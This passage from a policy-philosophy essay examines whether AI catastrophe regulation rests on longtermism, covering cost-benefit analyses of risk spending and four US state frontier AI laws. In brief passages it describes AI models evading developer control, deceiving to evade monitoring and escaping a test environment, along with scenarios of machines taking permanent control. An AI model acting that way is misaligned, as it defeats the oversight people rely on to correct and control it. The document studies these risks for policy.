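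A law can be legitimate without that much agreement behind it, but philosophers disagree about how much it needs. Rawls wanted officials to offer reasons that all citizens could share. Others, including the American philosopher Gerald Gaus, think it is enough for each citizen to have a sufficient reason of her own, even if her neighbours reject it. On this second view, known as convergence, the variety of the Statement's signatories counts in its favour. A Catholic may support a prohibition to protect human dignity and a trade unionist may support it to protect jobs, and neither has to persuade the other.

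Convergence justifies a law only if everyone bound by it has sufficient reason to accept it, including people who would never sign the statement. A woman with a fatal illness may hope that a more capable AI will find a treatment before she dies. She does not care about idolatry, and she does not expect to live long enough to see anyone lose a job to superintelligence. The signatures of a prince, a papal adviser and tens of thousands of others give her no reason to accept the delay.

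On Rawls's view, she is owed an argument from premises she shares. The best candidate in the Statement is the simplest, that a superintelligence nobody can control might kill her family and neighbours. She already cares about that. Whether it is reason enough for her depends on how likely such a disaster is, how much a prohibition would reduce the danger, and how much people like her would lose from the delay.

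## A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophe without longtermism

Governments weigh small risks of death against the cost of reducing them when they regulate car brakes or drinking water. They usually do this with cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts put a money value on a policy's benefits and costs and recommend it if the benefits are larger. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) applied this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They argued that the US government should spend far more on preventing such catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. In effect, they ran the removal test by dropping the longtermist premise and using official figures to see how much of the policy was still justified.

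Shulman and Thornley both come from inside the movement. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Their paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, but people who reject longtermism can still check the paper's numbers.

### Where the longtermist argument overshoots

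The best-known argument for longtermism holds that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because an enormous number of people could live in the future, their lives would probably be good, and it is better for more good lives to exist. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people do not accept this argument. They also think it goes too far, because a government that based policy on it would impose extreme sacrifices on people alive now for tiny reductions in risk.

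The arithmetic that could make an atrocity seem justified could also make enormous spending seem justified. If a government values each life at $7 million and counts only the 330 million people now living in the United States, a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction is worth $2.3 million. If it also counts the 10¹⁶ future people in Jason Matheny's low estimate, the same cut is worth about $70 trillion, more than twice what the US economy produces in a year.

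Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it acted on such calculations. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a very small risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose permanently isolated residents would train to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. They call such a programme "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and sustain it, because most citizens would withdraw their support.

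This objection differs from Rawls's. If most voters became strong longtermists, the programme would be acceptable in Shulman and Thornley's sense, but a citizen who rejected the doctrine would still be paying for it without a reason she could share.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so a legislator can understand the term without any theory of human potential. They propose that the United States fund a package of precautions for ten years:

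- about $176 billion for pandemic preparedness, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, based on the Biden administration's 2023 budget request
- about $122 billion for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens
- up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war
- up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance
- $0.8 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention

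The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They judge that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on that, they use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses to value one death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys, or from behaviour such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation's main figure was $11.8 million, and its range started at about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of that range.

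They assume that everyone in the world is equally likely to die in the catastrophe. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, an event that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
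| Value if the benefit came this year | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive | 80% of $646 billion | about $517 billion |

Dividing by 1.07¹⁰ discounts the benefits. Analysts give less weight to benefits that arrive later, partly because the government could have invested the money in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley use 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance they cite, and assume all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end. The last row leaves out children born during the decade, and the benefits still exceed the $400 billion cost.

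The package would cost each American about $1,200 over the decade and be worth about $1,960. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

The result is closer when Shulman and Thornley value years of healthy life instead of whole lives, as health economists often do. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion. At $50,000, a threshold American analysts still often cite, it would be worth half that, and the whole package would fail the cost-benefit test. They reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and hasn't been adjusted for inflation since the mid-1990s. This is a good reply, but a conservative version of the case still depends heavily on how life is valued.

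### AI on its own

AI accounts for about 3% of the package's cost, and protection against pandemics for almost all the rest. The case for the pandemic measures hardly depends on the catastrophe calculation. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, but there is no similar record for AI. Because the package is mostly vaccines and sewage monitoring, it could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part were worthless.

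Shulman and Thornley do not publish a separate calculation for AI, so the break-even figures below are new calculations from their numbers. If cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion of safety research would have to cut it by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000, to pay for itself. A regulation that cost the country $300 billion, about 1% of a year's output, would have to cut the risk by about 0.046 points, or one chance in 2,150.

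Using other official or cautious inputs changes these thresholds, but not by much. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated online) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

| Inputs | Break-even cut for $10 billion of research | Break-even cut for a $300 billion regulation |
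|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life | 0.0015 points | 0.046 points |
| $7 million per life, only people already alive | 0.0019 points | 0.058 points |
| $14.2 million per life | 0.0008 points | 0.023 points |

Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade if spread evenly. If he is right, and if all of that risk is a risk of mass death, the research has to remove only about 0.14% of it to be worth its cost, while the regulation has to remove about 4%. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the regulation has to remove nearly half of it. If the risk is below 0.046% per decade, the regulation would not be worth its cost even if it removed all of the risk.

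So the research passes a cost-benefit test under a wide range of views about the danger, but the regulation passes under only some of them. The regulation's cost is also harder to estimate, since most of it would be useful products and discoveries that people get later or never.

### What the standard leaves out

Removing longtermism changes which precautions a government should take. Shulman and Thornley admit that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reject some measures longtermists want, because they cost far more than people would pay for their own safety. Such a policy would also rank nuclear war higher than many longtermists do. Ord estimates only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential, but he estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century, which matters most to someone counting deaths among people alive now.

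The clearest omission is refuges, large shelters in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods". A refuge would save few of the people alive today, so it is poor value for the present generation, but it might save everyone who comes afterwards.

They nevertheless argue that the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because the best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures add less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the combined risk by 0.5 percentage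 points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

The example shows why returns diminish, but not how fast they diminish in practice. Longtermists have more reason to worry about this than the critics do, because a citizen who rejects longtermism loses nothing if the cheaper policy leaves more of the far future at risk.

### Altruistic willingness to pay

Shulman and Thornley still give longtermism a role in policy, through citizens' preferences. People will pay for things that do not benefit them, such as preserving a wilderness they will never visit. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that regulators should count this altruistic willingness to pay, and there are precedents. The US Department of Justice counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In 1989 a federal appeals court struck down a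 way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness simply existing.

By the same reasoning, if Americans would give an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on them. Longtermists may try to raise that figure by persuasion, and Shulman and Thornley are optimistic about their chances. They cite the 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, in which the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences. But people who change their answer when prompted may not pay anything.

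Shulman and Thornley do not discuss a difficulty with relying on average willingness to pay. An average of $5 might mean that one person in ten would pay $50 and the rest nothing. If the government then taxes everyone $5, nine people in ten pay for a doctrine they do not hold. The councillor who wanted shops closed because God commanded it could use the same method. If believers would pay enough to see the shops shut, an analyst who included that amount would recommend the Sabbath law, and the doctrine that the removal test took out would again influence the decision.

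Counting altruistic willingness to pay may be tolerable when deciding whether to fund refuges. A modest shelter budget seems more like spending on a national park than a restriction on liberty, and it probably falls outside the questions to which Rawls applied public reason. But altruistic willingness to pay should not count in favor of a law that stops people from doing their work or publishing their research, because the strength of some citizens' convictions does not give the others a reason to obey.

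### A commitment from longtermists

In the paper's most unusual proposal, Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit, as far as possible, to the standard of cost-benefit analysis plus altruistic willingness to pay whenever they act in politics. Longtermists could still try to change people's minds about the future, but they should not urge governments, even privately, to go beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. This would apply even after governments had funded every measure that meets the standard.

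One reason they give is that longtermists morally ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. The other is strategic, since people may fear that longtermists would use power to burden the present generation, and if so they will keep longtermists out of power, which leaves everyone less protected. Shulman and Thornley compare this to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the man can be trusted to pay once they reach town, so the man benefits from being known to keep such promises.

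If longtermists' commitment to the cost-benefit standard were only strategic, it would be as fragile as the truce between sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, because longtermists would lose their reason to keep it once they no longer needed anyone's trust. The moral reason for keeping it would still apply then. Outsiders cannot tell which reason motivates a particular official, so it helps that Shulman and Thornley also want the standard written into executive orders and statutes, where courts and opponents could enforce it.

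### Ord's objections

When the authors posted a draft online, Ord replied that he welcomed the project but doubted that concern for people alive today justified quite as much as they had claimed, and Thornley answered him.

One of Ord's objections was that the result depends on the United States being unusually large and rich. He estimated that Britain has a fifth of the people and that its government puts about a fifth of the value on a life, so the benefits to Britain would be about 25 times smaller and the package would fail a cost-benefit test there by a wide margin. Thornley suggested that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord pointed out that international agreements are hard to reach and that relying on them weakens the case.

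Ord also objected to testing the package as a whole. A government can buy the parts separately, and if the average part only just passes, the worse ones must fail. Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis would have to examine this, but said that their main calculation was deliberately pessimistic and that each part would plausibly pass on more reasonable inputs. The final chapter gives those inputs but does not estimate the effect of each measure, so it leaves Ord's objection to the package unanswered. The low break-even figure for AI research partly answers the objection in that case, although the last billion dollars would probably achieve less than the first.

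Ord and Thornley disagreed less about overshooting than it first appeared. Ord denied that longtermists must demand vast sacrifices, since a person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits on what a government may force people to give up. Others may care about extinction because they see humanity as a partnership between generations that theirs should not break. Ord's own proposals are modest. He has suggested that the world spend at least 100 times more on existential risks than it does, with 1% of world output as a possible long-term target. Thornley answered that the paper was criticizing the argument from the enormous number of future lives. He accepted that other longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but complained that they give a government no way to decide how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars.

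This reply identifies the main practical advantage of cost-benefit analysis, which is that it has a stopping point. But a limit on sacrifice is also a stopping point, though a less precise one. And Ord is right that few longtermists have asked for the programme Shulman and Thornley warn against.

Their sharpest disagreement was about democracy. Ord thought the phrase "democratically unacceptable" confused what voters would refuse with what would be wrong. He argued that politicians may lead the public towards moral aims it does not yet share, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley said that he and his co-author did not object to advocacy for future people, but thought it wrong for governments to spend far more than citizens would be willing to pay. Ord agreed in extreme cases, such as halving everyone's income to cut the risk by one in a million, but he would not call a rule undemocratic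 merely because it required spending $10 million to save a tenth of a statistical life. Thornley conceded that a policy is democratically unacceptable only if its cost exceeds citizens' willingness to pay by a large absolute amount as well as a large factor.

Rawls's view explains the slavery example better than either of them does. The abolitionists were ahead of public opinion, but they could defend their demand by appealing to the constitutional value of equal liberty. A politician who asks for heavy sacrifices on behalf of trillions of possible people may have no such defense.

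Finally, Ord warned that cost-benefit analysis bores voters and repels some. Thornley replied that the analysis was meant to determine which policies governments should fund, and that advocates could also use longtermist arguments to win support for them. Rawls's proviso allows this, as long as the public reasons are enough by themselves.

### Testing the risk estimates

The chapter takes its risk estimates largely from Ord. Over the next century, they are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley treat the three risks as independent and get a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. They cite other sources with broadly similar figures, including a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Still, critics who think most of the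 alarming estimates come from one community will notice that these come largely from that community's best-known author.

Ord's 10% estimate for AI uses his wide definition of existential risk, so it includes futures in which machines take permanent control and people live on. Shulman and Thornley add it to their total as though every such future killed at least 5 billion people. Their paper was written to avoid contested values, but it makes the confusion that Cremer and Kemp warned about. A corrected analysis would count only the outcomes that kill that many people. If those made up half of Ord's figure, the $300 billion regulation would have to remove about 9% of the deadly risk from AI instead of 4%.

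The slip doesn't change the main calculation, which starts from the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk and doesn't use the 1.85% figure. The size of the total risk matters only for judging whether a cut that large is believable. On Ord's figures, the package has to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk.

The 0.1-point estimate is therefore the most important number in the paper, and it is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in every way our evidence leaves open, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. Nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the chance of mass death. The research could even raise that chance if weak safety results persuaded companies to release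 systems they would otherwise hold back.

Calculations by economists outside the movement depend on the same unknown. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considered only the risk from AI and gave future generations no weight. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. How much to spend also depends on how far spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, far more than Shulman and Thornley ask for.

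Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33.1%, where the risk was low or the spending achieved little. In the main case, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% while keeping the other inputs the same is enough to bring optimal spending to zero. The percentages of simulations depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile. His model does support the more limited conclusion that a purely selfish citizen can have strong reason to pay for AI safety. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people need not think disaster is 90% likely before they want to act.

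Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk, even on the low estimates they associate with Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. But their planner gives up this consumption for ever, so the calculation extends well beyond the lifetimes of people alive today. This makes the result less useful than Jones's for the removal test.

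A further problem is that present lives alone can justify spending large sums on reductions in risk too small to detect. In an earlier dispute over whether particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, the judge Richard Posner adjusted the value of a life when the chance of losing it was tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects the adjustment, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely it is to be lost, and values each life at $5 million. With nearly 7 billion people then alive, the total comes to about $34,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing everyone would count as a cost of about $34 billion. Counting only present lives puts a ceiling on the spending, which the longtermist argument lacks, but a one-in-65,000 cut in risk is still far too small for anyone to confirm that research achieved it.

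### Whether cost-benefit analysis is neutral

Since Ronald Reagan's presidency, executive orders have required US agencies to carry out cost-benefit analyses of major regulations, and courts have struck down some rules because agencies ignored those analyses. The method is therefore a familiar part of public argument, though it still involves contested values.

The discount rate is one example. In November 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the government's guide to regulatory analysis, and lowered the rate to 2%, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Donald Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the revision and restored the 2003 rates of 3% and 7%, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. At 2%,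 Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion becomes about $1.04 trillion, although the danger is the same.

The choice of discount rate matters much more over longer periods. At 7% a year, one death today counts as much as about 870 deaths a century from now, and at 2% as much as about seven. A longtermist could fairly object that using the higher rate also imposes a doctrine, namely that our great-grandchildren barely matter. Economists who defend that rate can answer that money invested today would leave those descendants richer. The dispute matters less for a ten-year AI programme, because the threshold for justifying the $10 billion of research is low at either rate.

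A deeper objection, from critics of utilitarianism, is that cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across people, so it can approve a policy that ruins a few if enough others gain a little. Rawls rejected utilitarianism partly for this reason. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so an analyst who used each person's own figure would value the rich more highly. Agencies avoid this by applying one average to everyone, which is itself a judgement about equality, though one most citizens could accept.

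A policy can have a large net benefit for Americans on average and still give the woman with a fatal illness no self-interested reason to support it. If she will die within ten years, a precaution whose benefit comes at the end of the decade does nothing for her, and a rule that delays her treatment could take away her chance to survive. This hardly matters for $10 billion of research, because her share is about $30. For a costly regulation, the government should also explain to her why it is fair, and perhaps exempt medical uses. Constant surveillance of everyone might likewise pass a cost-benefit test if the danger were great enough, but the government would still have to justify the loss of basic liberties on other grounds.

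People who oppose AI regulation also use cost-benefit analysis, so the method is not exclusive to the AI safety movement. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because the benefits of AI are certain and there is no consensus on the danger. But a lack of consensus does not make the probability zero, and a careful analyst would multiply the harm by some estimate of its likelihood. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also notes that where a catastrophe is possible, Sunstein asks only that regulators reach their goal at the lowest cost, not that they do a full cost-benefit analysis. This leaves open how much safety they should aim for.

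Even a citizen who distrusts cost-benefit analysis can use Shulman and Thornley's figures to ask the government for consistency. If $10 billion of research cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 18,150 expected American lives at about $550,000 each. The Department of Transportation considers road safety measures worthwhile at up to $14.2 million per life. A government that spends that much on road safety should explain why it won't spend far less per life on AI safety. It could reply that it can count road deaths, whereas the 0.01 points is a guess, but that would be a disagreement about evidence.

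## Frontier AI laws and what their texts assume

Shulman and Thornley calculated what a government could justify spending on safety. Since then, three American states have written duties for AI developers into law, so we can apply the removal test to actual statutes. All three cover frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, which they define as those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

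California's legislature passed the first such measure, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) attributes the veto to fears that the bill would stifle innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the milder of the two. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed.

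### Three laws and a veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It defined a "critical harm" as one that such a model causes or materially enables in any of these ways:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
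- A model acting with limited human oversight does harm on that scale, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, prepare a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The state could have sought penalties for violations that hurt people, damaged property or threatened public safety. These could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

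SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" differently. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

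Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and must not retaliate against safety staff who warn of a catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people and would have required audits from 2030. The enacted law has a lower threshold and does not require audits.

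New York's bill started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that it barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor signed it in December but negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text, dropped the bar on deployment and copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

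Illinois used the same definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state was the first to require independent audits.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
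| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Bar on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

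The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has met the Act's requirements and followed its own framework, but not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a lax framework could pass every year. The law firm Akerman compares the Act to federal securities law, because it makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The penalties are also small, since a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

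### Looking for the doctrine in the text

A contested doctrine could remain in a law's definitions, as it did in the Sabbath example, so the statutes' findings, definitions and duties are worth reading separately.

SB 1047 opened with four findings. The one about danger was that AI without proper human controls might help create "novel threats to public safety and security", including weapons of mass destruction. SB 53 has sixteen findings, and most concern transparency, public trust and the burden on smaller companies. One lists the dangers as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's ten findings follow California's closely but refer to catastrophic risks without listing any. The Illinois Act has no findings and begins with its definitions. None of the findings, definitions or duties in the four texts mentions extinction, future generations or posthumans.

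These definitions would also be odd for a strong longtermist to write. They cover both a disaster that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone, but the laws attach no extra duty to the second. For someone who thinks nearly all value lies in the far future, the difference between the two is almost all that matters. Bostrom also counts peaceful but permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but it would fall outside these definitions because it kills nobody and destroys no property.

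A minuscule chance of extermination, like the one cited by the person who tried to persuade Gebru, would be hard to describe as a "foreseeable and material" risk. None of the statutes sets a minimum probability, so courts may have to decide how small a chance counts. But "foreseeable" and "material" are ordinary legal words, and judges are unlikely to stretch them to cover a chance of one in a billion.

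The clause about a model evading control comes closest to the AI safety movement's special concerns. It applies only if the escape could contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A critic who thinks this belongs in science fiction is making a claim about what machines can do. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment, though casualties from such an escape remain hypothetical.

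The laws may be too narrow to catch incidents of that kind. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model hacks a company and nobody is hurt, the developer must report it only in two cases. The first is when the damage reaches the catastrophic level. The second is when the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A legislature preoccupied with AI doom would presumably have required developers to report less serious losses of control as well.

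To pass the removal test, a law also needs enough support from the premises that remain. If complying with one of these laws cost developers a combined $50 million a year (an invented figure), the law would have to save about 3.5 expected lives a year to cover that cost. This values each life at $14.2 million, the current federal figure. If the only danger were a disaster that killed 51 people, the law would have to cut the yearly chance of one by about 7 percentage points, which is implausible. For a disaster that killed 10,000 people, a cut of one chance in 2,800 would be enough. So the case for the laws depends on disasters well above the legal threshold, but not on extinction. The true cost may be lower than $50 million because, according to both the California and New York findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

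SB 1047 is a harder case because its duties were heavier. A ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous product needs no theory about the far future, and American courts already apply the bill's standard of "reasonable care" to manufacturers and drivers. But a release ban can burden a developer much more than a requirement to publish a document. Opponents were especially worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The shutdown duty was narrower than some of them feared, since it covered only copies that the developer controlled. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that other people's modified copies would not cause a critical harm, which is difficult to promise about software it has given away. This objection, which has nothing to do with longtermism, might be reason enough to reject the bill.

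The last item in SB 1047's definition, "other grave harms", deserved some suspicion because an official with unusual views could have tried to apply it to unusual harms. Those harms would still have had to threaten public safety on a scale comparable to mass casualties. The bill also would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the law's coverage, with one seat reserved for an expert in AI safety. Critics of the movement could fairly have asked who would fill that seat, but one member could not have controlled the board. Other seats were for the open-source community, the AI industry and specialists in weapons and cybersecurity. California's later law has neither the open-ended item nor the board.

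Critics have a stronger case against what the definitions leave out. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over two years would probably not count. Nor would software that denied jobs to 100,000 Black applicants, because it would not kill anyone. Silva found the same priorities in the companies' own safety frameworks, which these laws now require large developers to publish. Legislators can answer that other laws cover discrimination and defective products. That is a good answer where it is true, but otherwise they need to defend the omission on grounds of equal treatment.

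Extinction did come up in the legislature. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1047 for its members, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". So at least some of the bill's supporters had extinction in mind, and the legislators knew it. But the letter used "extinction" in its plain sense, which involves no philosophy of the far future.

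### "Doomers", capture and campaign money

Opponents of SB 1047 often attacked the people behind it, calling them "doomers" or effective altruists. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that regulation of AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a handful of "delusional think-tanks". The bill did have ties to effective altruism. California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and one of SB 1047's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Center itself had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

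The bills' sponsors and supporters described them in plainer terms. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, called it a "commonsense measure" that turned the large companies' own commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared his RAISE Act to the seatbelts and airbags that any parent would want in a car. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes Governor JB Pritzker's hope that the state would lead in "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". The Daily Herald quotes a supporter of the Illinois law who feared that a few companies would otherwise "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people".

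The legislative record suggests that support for these bills extended beyond a small ideological group. The California Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. However, legislators sometimes vote for bills they have barely read.

A more serious complaint is about who advises legislators. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, many of them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him the network was steering Congress towards speculative dangers and away from present ones. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation. Horizon says it takes no policy positions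 and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

Two months later Bordelon reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed AI fellows in Senate offices under a similar arrangement, with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. If a philanthropist's money is a reason to doubt a fellow's advice, a chip company's money is a stronger reason, because the company has products to sell.

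In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was to blame for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Dario Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller firms from its main requirements.

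We can check much of this dispute against the statutes. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary by a supporter of the New York bill, rejected the claim that it would burden 9,000 startups, replying that none of them would have to do anything and calling the claim "pure bad faith". The first point is almost right under the enacted text. A startup that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents and publish some basic facts, but SB 1047's drafters expected training on that scale to cost around $100 million, which few startups can afford. The accusation of bad faith was unnecessary, because opponents may have honestly misread the bill and their motives don't affect whether the claim is true.

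Sacks's and LeCun's charges also conflict. One is that the advocates of regulation believe something absurd, and the other is that they are pretending to believe it for money. Marc Andreessen combined the two in a 2023 essay, borrowing a story from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drink, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and the executives who want protection from competitors are the bootleggers. The story describes well how coalitions form, but it doesn't show whether the laws they support reduce harm.

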